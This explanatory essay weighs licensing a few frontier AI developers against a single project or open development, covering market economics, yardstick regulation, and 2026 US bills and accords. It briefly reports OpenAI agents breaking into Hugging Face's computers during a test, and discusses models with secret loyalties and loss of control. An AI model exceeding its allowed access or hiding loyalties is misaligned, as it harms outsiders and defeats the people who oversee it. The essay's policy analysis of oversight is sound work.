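# Licensing a few frontier AI developers as a middle path between one project and open development

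## What a licensed oligopoly of AI developers would be

A licensed oligopoly of AI developers is a market in which only a few government-licensed companies may train or release the most capable AI models. The companies compete with one another under public oversight. This arrangement falls between the two alternatives that some people favor, a single supervised project and a field open to anyone.

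An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to consider what the others will do. An airline with two rivals on a route, for example, has to think about both when it sets a fare. By that definition, AI had an oligopoly before anyone proposed to license it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes "a small oligopoly of large and well-entrenched players" that controls the technologies beneath the AI applications people use. The paper criticizes an unregulated market, whereas licensing would add a legal barrier to entry to the economic one and give public officials a say in how the licensed companies behave.

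The phrase "licensed oligopoly" comes mostly from analysts, and people who propose licenses seldom describe their own plans that way. They write about dangerous capabilities, safety conditions and the size of training runs. Rules based on these limit the field to a few companies, whether or not the proposers want that.

The companies in question are frontier developers, meaning those that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training is the long computation that uses data to set a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Because the frontier moves, a company that matched the best models in 2024 and then stopped training new ones is no longer a frontier developer.

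### What makes a license different from other rules

A license is permission that a company must have before it can lawfully carry out an activity, and an authority can refuse it, grant it on conditions or revoke it. Four milder instruments often come up in the same debates, and all of them let a company go ahead without anyone's consent.

Registration requires a company to tell the authority who it is and what it is doing, but the authority cannot turn away a company that has filled in the form. Disclosure requires a company to publish or hand over information, such as safety test results, and a company that discloses alarming results has still complied. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's statements against its records and systems. A bad audit may lead to fines or embarrassment, though often after the model has been built. In voluntary certification, a recognized body states that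 a product meets a standard, but a company can still sell its product without the certificate.

In practice the instruments overlap. Licensing authorities usually impose registration, disclosure and audits as conditions of the license. A registration that officials may suspend at will works much like a license, and so does a "voluntary" certificate once every large customer insists on it. A useful test is that a rule is a license, whatever its title, if a company may not lawfully begin until the authority replies.

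A license can cover a company, a training run, or a model's release, and proposals and bills differ on which they would require. A company license determines who may be in the business at all. A training license comes before the model exists. A release license comes later, when the developer already has the finished model on its own computers, where its staff can use it and a thief can try to steal it.

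### From one project to open development

Under a single project, only one national or international organization trains frontier models. Under open development, anyone may train them, and some developers publish open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Supporters of a single project fear that open development would lead rivals to race and give anyone access to dangerous capabilities. Supporters of open development fear that a single project would give whoever runs it power that nobody outside could check.

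Arrangements for AI development can differ in who gets access to the finished models as well as in how many organizations train them. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) with several. One way it suggests to soften a single project is to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. Training would then be a monopoly, but the market for access would be competitive. Conversely, several licensed developers could each keep their best model for themselves and a few chosen customers. According to the note, competition gives companies a strong reason to sell good products widely, a reason that a single project would lack unless policy supplied it, and policy is easier to reverse than competition.

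### A cap on the number, or a threshold that anyone may cross

Licensing a few developers can mean two different arrangements. In the first, the law fixes the number of licenses. New York limits its taxi medallions this way, so a driver with a clean record and a good car still cannot run a yellow cab without one. In the second, the law requires a license for any developer or model above a set threshold of computing, spending or capability, and the authority licenses every applicant that meets the conditions. Driving licenses work this way, with no limit on their number.

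If a threshold license leaves only a few companies in the market, cost is the reason. Let F be what it costs to train and keep up a frontier model, L the cost of meeting the license conditions, and π(n) the operating profit that each company can expect when n of them compete. Companies keep entering as long as

π(n) ≥ F + L

and the market settles at the largest n for which this holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole market yields $60 billion a year in operating profit, shared equally, and that staying at the frontier costs $10 billion a year. Six companies can cover their costs. Add $2 billion a year for license conditions and five can. Now raise the frontier cost to $25 billion. Two companies survive with the license and two without it, so the license has changed nothing about the number. The example is too kind to entrants, since in a real market each new rival tends to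 push prices down and shrink the total. But it shows why the same rule can exclude companies at one moment and be almost irrelevant to market structure at another.

If a company meets every condition but applies after all the licenses have been issued, the authority must refuse it under a cap but would license it under a threshold with no cap. A cap therefore requires someone to choose among qualified applicants, by auction, lottery or judgment. It also makes the license valuable, because license holders earn profits that outsiders cannot compete away. An authority that may reject a qualified applicant because the market has enough developers is operating a cap, even if no statute mentions a number.

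A cap also needs a threshold, because the law has to define the activity that it reserves for licensed developers. Below the threshold, open development continues as before. A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, unless officials raise it. A threshold that covers any model within a certain distance of the best existing one continues to apply only to the leaders.

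### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. In the current version, from October 2026, 60% of the index comes from private test sets or held-out answers, so developers are less able to train their models on the questions. The table gives the best score found for each of six companies.

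| Company | Country | Model | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | November 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | October 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 2026 |

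The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is its predecessor's 57 plus the 5-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All three leading models came out within nine days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and none of them has open weights.

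So three companies are at the frontier on this index, and the next one is 14 points behind the third. The companies just behind are harder to rank. Meta, for example, had the best model on one of the nine evaluations in October, a test of work with PDF documents. The research institute Epoch AI has a wider list, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The data are from 1 September 2026, before the autumn releases. Anthropic's best model then stood at 162.5 and OpenAI's at 161.7. Six companies followed between 155 and 157.5: Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The frontier on this scale has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the last of the six was a little over six months behind the leader. Google moved from that group into the leading three within about ten weeks, so either list could change quickly.

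Developers can raise a model's score on both indexes by tuning it to do well on public tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the real gap between open and closed models larger than the scores suggest. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, which is consistent with that evidence. The 12-point figure counts a Moonshot model as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models whose weights anyone could download, the gap was 26 points.

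A licensing threshold just below the best models would cover three companies. A threshold set seven months behind the leader would have covered eight in September, three of them Chinese. An American license would apply to those three only where they operate or sell in the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

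### Why there are so few

Nearly all the cost of a frontier model comes before the first customer. In a 2023 study for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek described high fixed costs and very low marginal costs, the costs of serving one more user. If F is the fixed cost, c the marginal cost and Q the amount that customers use, the average cost per unit is F/Q + c, which falls as Q grows. A developer with many customers can therefore charge less than a small one and still cover its costs. Vipra and Korinek also found economies of scope, meaning that one company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can build one each.

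The fixed cost also keeps rising. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reported in 2024 that AI companies had increased the computing used for frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year over fifteen years, and expected this to continue for at least another three to five. If it has, a frontier model in late 2026 takes about seventeen times as much computing as one from two years before. Cheaper chips offset part of the increase, but even if the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the cost of a leading training run would nearly triple annually. A run that cost $500 million would have a successor costing about $4 billion two years later. The dollar amounts are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a newcomer has to pay much more to enter than the previous generation of models cost.

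Money alone does not secure enough computing. Narechania and Sitaraman called chip production extremely concentrated, citing ChatGPT's dependence on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Three companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominated the cloud services through which most developers rent such chips. The chips also need buildings and electricity. Each step up at the frontier needs a larger power supply, because a new generation of chips does not save nearly enough energy to offset a fourfold rise in computing. A developer has to commit capital to all this years before it knows whether the model will sell. Google owns one of the three large clouds, so it does not have to rent. Anthropic sells its newest model through all three, and so through a direct competitor. Developers also face a shortage of people who can build such systems, and of good training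 data, because they have used up much of the public text on the internet.

Costs of this shape could create a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. In the simple case above, one developer serves everybody for F + cQ, while three developers together spend 3F + cQ on the same output because they pay for training three times. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, an American policy research institute, adapts general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way companies produce foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses). It then applies them to the market at the time, in which the main products were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

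One company had been well ahead not long before. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has led for as long since. The market now has more than one seller, but still only a few. One reason may be that demand grew along with the fixed cost, so several developers can each spread it over enough customers. Another may be that the products differ. In October, when Artificial Analysis listed the best model on each of its nine evaluations, the winners came from five companies, including Moonshot and Meta. Buyers who care about different kinds of work therefore have reason to choose different suppliers.

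Prices have been falling too. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Eight days later OpenAI made the same cut, from the same starting prices, to its own flagship model. The matching cuts are consistent with hard competition, though a single pair of prices cannot show how much further either company could have gone. A newcomer would have to recover the whole cost of reaching the frontier while competing with prices that the incumbents had just lowered by a fifth.

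## The case for licensing a few developers

Supporters of a licensed oligopoly see one danger in open development and another in a single project. They argue that public officials could keep control of a small group of companies, but not of a single project or of open development.

Supporters of licensing argue that some AI capabilities are too dangerous for everyone to have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists four areas of risk in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026): cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A model that might help someone make a weapon therefore has to be checked before it is released.

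A single holder of such capabilities would be too powerful. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that people and companies behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. An organization strong enough to ignore everyone else escapes that pressure. People hide bad news from its leaders, and those who want power try to join it. Good intentions at the start would be little protection.

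If a government licensed only a few frontier developers, each would face others of similar strength, and officials could inspect them all closely. Suppose inspecting one developer takes 50 specialists. Inspecting four would take 200, which a government could perhaps hire. Inspecting 400 would take 20,000, and no government is likely to find that many people who understand the work.

Officials can then threaten to revoke a company's license, but the threat is credible only if the country can do without that company. If there is only one licensee, revoking its license ends the supply of new frontier models, so officials would hesitate whatever the company had done. If one of two equal licensees loses its license, the other has to double in size and becomes a monopolist. If one of four does, the remaining three can replace it by each serving a third more customers.

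A license that is easy to revoke can discourage investment, though. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, a survey by the economists Armstrong and Sappington, lists this as one drawback of temporary franchises, since a company may not invest if it could lose its position before the investment pays off. This would strongly affect frontier developers, which have to invest years ahead. Longer, more secure licenses would encourage investment, but they would also weaken the threat of revocation.

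Licensing several developers also means paying for training several times. *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding* (Harada and Yamauchi, 2014) summarizes a 1992 argument by the economists Auriol and Laffont that two companies can be better than one, even when fixed costs double, because the regulator can compare them.

### Comparing one company with another

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a remedy for monopolies such as local utilities, which have little reason to cut costs when the regulator sets prices to cover whatever they spend. Under his scheme, the price that a firm receives depends on the costs of other, identical firms. With n firms in n separate markets, firm i charges

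pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' unit costs) / (n − 1)

and also receives a payment equal to the average amount that the others spent on reducing their costs. Firm i's own costs appear in neither figure, so it keeps every dollar it saves and gains nothing by padding its expenses. In equilibrium each firm cuts its costs by the efficient amount, although the regulator never knew what that amount was.

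An AI regulator would care more about safety work than about prices, but it could compare companies in the same way. Suppose it wants every new model tested for help with biological weapons, and its only licensee replies that the test takes six months. The regulator can't tell whether the test is that slow or the company is hoping officials will drop the requirement. If there were four licensees and three did the test in six weeks, the fourth would have to explain why it needed longer.

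The regulator also has to leave a company's own time out of the average it uses to set that company's allowance. If it allows each company the average time of all four, the allowance is (26 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 11 weeks, and the company that claims 26 weeks gains five weeks by doing so. If it uses the average of the other three, that company gets six weeks whatever it claims. Harada and Yamauchi found the same difference when they modeled Japanese regional transport. Every company did best by reporting a high cost when the regulator included that company's own report in the average, but had no reason to lie when the regulator left it out.

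Two companies can be enough, as Armstrong and Sappington explain, provided that a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Here is an example with invented numbers. If the test is really slow for company A, there is a 20% chance that company B finds it quick. If it is quick for A, the chance is 80%. The regulator fines A $100 million when A calls the test slow and B calls it quick, and pays A $25 million when both call it slow. Assuming that B is truthful, A's expected result from calling the test slow, in millions of dollars, is

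- if A is honest: 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0
- if A is lying: 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 100 = −75

This is practical only if the companies are fairly similar. If the two chances were 45% and 55%, the regulator would need a fine of more than $400 million to deter a lie as strongly.

Safety tests are harder to compare than costs, because the three fast companies may simply be careless. A regulator that looked only at the time taken would then punish the careful one. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences the regulator can observe, and he notes that Medicare, the American public health insurance program, pays hospitals in a very similar way, according to the patient's diagnostic group. An AI regulator would need a similar adjustment, or it could have all four companies test the same model and compare their findings as well as their times.

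Comparison can also discourage companies from improving. If a developer invents a faster test and publishes it, its rivals speed up and the regulator allows the inventor less time. Armstrong and Sappington describe this problem for cost-cutting that benefits other firms, and Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, found that the method may discourage investment that would let firms operate efficiently. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* covers a related problem, the ratchet effect, in which a firm has a reason to hide low costs because revealing them can lead to stricter rules later. A regulator that wants developers to share safety methods would probably have to reward sharing directly.

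### Rivals, employees and customers

Companies watch one another without being told to. In a Forethought note comparing one western project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. They worry especially about secret loyalties, undetected biases in an AI system toward the interests of its developer or a small group. A rival can buy access to a competitor's model and look for such biases, but it can't test a model kept for internal use, so evidence about those models has to come from inspectors or employees.

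Employees are freer to speak out when they can work elsewhere. If there is only one project, an engineer who reports misconduct may never work on frontier models again. With four licensed developers, three other employers remain, and they have little reason to mind bad news about a competitor. Contracts that bar departing staff from speaking would undermine this protection, so a regulator could forbid them as a condition of the license.

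Customers can also switch developers. Cotton-Barratt expects competing projects to sell their services widely, which would make the rest of the world more capable and harder to exploit. Buyers could then demand strong evidence that a system has no secret loyalties. A government with four suppliers, unlike a government with one, can reject a supplier's terms and take its contracts elsewhere, although moving data and retraining staff costs money. The matching price cuts of November 2026 suggest that developers already take losing customers seriously.

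In Cotton-Barratt's picture, no company could set the terms alone, because the others could punish one that behaved badly, as well as anyone who refused to join in. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* similarly recommends distributing powerful AI among several holders as a check on seizures of power, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks.

In the comments under the Forethought essay, Davidson wrote that one responsible developer can change what everyone expects of the rest. If it makes advanced AI safe and still competes commercially, the others lose their excuse for not doing the same. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved AI safety, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. This depends on whether the two can limit the damage the other three do. Davidson thinks they can at current capabilities and for the next few years, but he concedes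 that they might not be able to once AI can design weapons that could end the world. A critic in the same discussion doubted that companies would share the solution, because that would give competitors valuable intellectual property.

### Who holds the position

Few people who hold part of this argument hold all of it. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they say they could easily be wrong. As an example of good rules for several projects, they suggest requiring a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI, which amounts to a training license.

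A commenter objected that rules this strict are themselves centralization, because one body then decides who may train which models. An author replied that the essay uses "centralization" only for a single project that does all the initial training, and that the best arrangements with several projects would include rules that control new training runs. A later comment from the same side ranked two projects above both one and six. The discussion offers little more on how many developers "a few" means.

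Cotton-Barratt does not propose licenses in his deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralization. He thinks three projects would be considerably less worrying than one but would still centralize a lot of power.

A company can support licensing without wanting to limit the number of developers. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test models above a computing threshold and the government to have the power to block releases that present unacceptable risks, but he sets no limit on how many companies may pass. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so the two companies disagree on whether anyone should have that power. Either company would gain if compliance costs kept smaller competitors out, which is a reason to judge their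 plans on the details.

### Four conditions

The licensed companies have to remain rivals. If all four tell the regulator that the test takes six months, the regulator learns no more than it would from one company. Armstrong and Sappington note that companies can come to exaggerate together, and they cite a finding that comparison between colluding firms loses nearly all its value as the firms become more alike. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms that face the regulator repeatedly. Collusion was harder to sustain when the regulator rewarded the firm that told the truth. Fining the liar does less, because the other firm gains nothing by being honest. The reward has to exceed what a firm saves by joining in the lie, including what it could expect to save in later rounds.

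New companies have to be able to get licenses. Otherwise each revocation permanently shrinks the group, from four to three and then to two, and officials become more reluctant to revoke the next license. The possibility of entry also puts competitive pressure on existing licensees. In one of Armstrong and Sappington's models, companies bid for a monopoly franchise, and each has private knowledge of its own costs. If every bidder has an even chance of having low costs and they don't collude, their combined expected excess profit halves with each additional bidder, so four bidders together expect an eighth of what a lone bidder would.

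The regulator has to be independent of both politicians and the companies. Officials who can revoke a license for unsafe conduct can also threaten to revoke it for other reasons. A column in Fortune (2026) describes how the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the Pentagon's preferred contract terms. The administration did this without a licensing law. Under a licensing law without safeguards, it would have had more power over the company, and four companies that all depended on the goodwill of the same officials would be a much weaker check on the government. Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and would limit the power to block releases to his four areas of risk.

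Licensing a few developers works well only if no company is far ahead of the others. If one is, customers have no good substitute for its models, rivals can't easily judge its work, and officials would lose the country's best system by revoking its license. In late 2026 the top three companies were close together on the Artificial Analysis index and well ahead of the rest. To limit a leader's advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. If computing for frontier models still grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gap is about twenty months of growth. Effective computing also counts better algorithms, so it grows faster, and the lead would be shorter than that.

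## What the licensing proposals and bills would do

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, he agreed that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous" for the country's position in AI. Several other licensing plans appeared between the two hearings, and Congress adopted none.

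Nine days after Altman's first testimony, Microsoft published a plan that called for licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft itself would have needed a license. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues from companies, universities and research institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one possibility. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body that would license companies building general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or building AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. The campaign group ControlAI went furthest in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposed separate licenses for training runs, large computing facilities and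 new uses of approved models.

Governments adopted reporting requirements instead of licensing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the Commerce Department of any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models before deployment, but it has not become law. ControlAI now campaigns mainly for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

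### The proposals of 2026

Amodei revived the idea in his June 2026 essay, which used aviation as the model for testing AI. An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design. The comparison is reasonable about who bears the burden of proof but less so about timing, because certifying an airliner takes years and a frontier model is usually out of date within months.

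Amodei set out a fuller plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main parts. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would check the model, and the government could block any it finds unsafe. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside each company. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in September, and now reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

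In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for such rules on the grounds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to authorize advanced models.

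Much would depend on where officials drew the line between models they could authorize and models the law banned. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the sponsors' summary covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. Current models already beat most people at some mental tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The ban could therefore cover models on sale today if officials applied the definition task by task, but it might cover nothing for years if they required a system to match people at everything.

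Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework based on the supervision of national banks. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. A chartered company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both, and could not run a search engine or a social network. Google would therefore have to separate its models from its cloud and its search engine, and Meta would have to separate its models from Facebook. The framework doesn't define an "AI company," so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

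### Three bills that rely on the Commerce Department

Three narrower bills are closer to the center of the debate. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, to be circulated for comment before they introduce it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July.

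*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three bills it compares would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize the testing of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. It calls only the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime, because a company would need approval before each release.

Whether a law requires approval or only lets officials block a release matters most when officials do nothing. Suppose a developer submits a model and an understaffed regulator has not answered after three months. If the law requires approval, the developer has to keep waiting, but if officials only have the power to block, the developer can go ahead with the release and the public may get an unchecked model.

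The SAFE AI Act falls between the two. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, could use it. A company would therefore in effect have to wait for government permission to use its own model. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organizations.

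The draft would also regulate AI models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for harm from unintended actions their models took against outsiders, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face in July.

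| Proposal | What needs permission | What else officials could do | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Each release of an advanced model | Block dangerous models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Nothing formally, but government tests come before any use | Block a release, order an emergency halt, limit growth in capabilities | Commerce Secretary and the testing office | Discussion draft |
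| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nothing | Block dangerous models | Commerce Department | Outline published 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced models | Enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Announced 3 September |
| Jayapal framework | The company itself, and each high-risk system | Order dominant companies to split up | Congress or a new charter authority | Framework, not yet a bill |

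The proposals in the table set conditions and thresholds, and none would issue a fixed number of licenses. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed thresholds. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure from Biden's order. The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, so a small company that heavily modified someone else's open-weight model might exceed the threshold with little computing of its own.

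According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, the July bill would count a developer as "large" if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Smaller developers would only have to report on their models and on incidents. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, so it would easily cover the leading companies and leave out most start-ups.

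Under the July bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organizations that audit developers, rather than the developers themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." Descriptions of the November revision differ. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the revision would set a federal minimum for safeguards, while Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in it. Both could be right if developers must have safeguards but may largely choose their own.

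The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after something has gone wrong. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

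### One model under the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but not before training it. Suppose the act is in force and a developer trains a model from 1 January 2028 to the end of April. If an independent verification organization starts its tests in May and takes eight weeks, and the regulator then takes four weeks to approve the model, customers would get it in late July, twelve weeks after training ended.

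At the recent rate of progress, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 3 points in twelve weeks, and in September 2026 the second-best company was about 4 points ahead of the third. A twelve-week review would erase most of such a lead if the developer's rivals did not face the same wait, but it would leave the order unchanged if they did. Developers outside American jurisdiction would gain on all those that had to wait. Among released models, the average Chinese lag would shrink from seven months to a little over four.

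During those twelve weeks, the developer's engineers could use the new model to help build the next one, because a release license does not restrict internal use. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test the model before the engineers could use it. Amodei's waiting period addresses the same gap. If it ran from the end of training, a 90-day wait would cover the whole review, but a 60-day wait would let the engineers use the model for more than three weeks while the regulator could still reject it.

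The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal agencies, would protect companies that apply for or hold a license, unless Congress provides otherwise. It requires agencies to decide license applications within a reasonable time, and courts can set aside arbitrary refusals. Before revoking a license, an agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation is willful or public safety requires faster action. The act's definition of a license includes approvals, registrations and charters, so these protections would also cover a charter from Jayapal's new authority.

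### What the federal government already does

Some of this already happens without a law requiring it. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the administration's AI plan in 2025, calls current practice an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

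An informal regime is quick to set up and can change as fast as the technology, but it leaves few options for a company that disagrees with the outcome. The company doesn't know in advance what would count as a good reason to hold back its model, officials have no deadline, and there may be no formal decision to challenge in court. In theory the company can ignore the officials, but they also award federal contracts, and the administration had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in an earlier dispute. A second company with a similar model might get a different answer and never find out why.

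The administration added an industry agreement on 29 September, signed by Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

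The force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. Each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not let the auditor or the government stop a release.

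### The constitutional objections

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to a release license. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, is invalid. Opponents of licensing argue that publishing a model is speech, since a model consists of information and produces text. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before posting encryption source code online. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent. A year later, another appeals court took a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley*.

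Defenders of licensing reply that the government may regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Such rules must serve a substantial public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. This argument is stronger for weights than for source code, because programmers read and discuss source code, while hardly anyone reads a file of trillions of numbers for what it expresses. A company that only sells access to its model is even further from publishing, so developers of open weights would probably have the strongest First Amendment claim.

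A model's output is harder to classify. A test for help with biological weapons examines what the model writes, and courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on the content of speech. But courts haven't settled whether the output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's words were speech.

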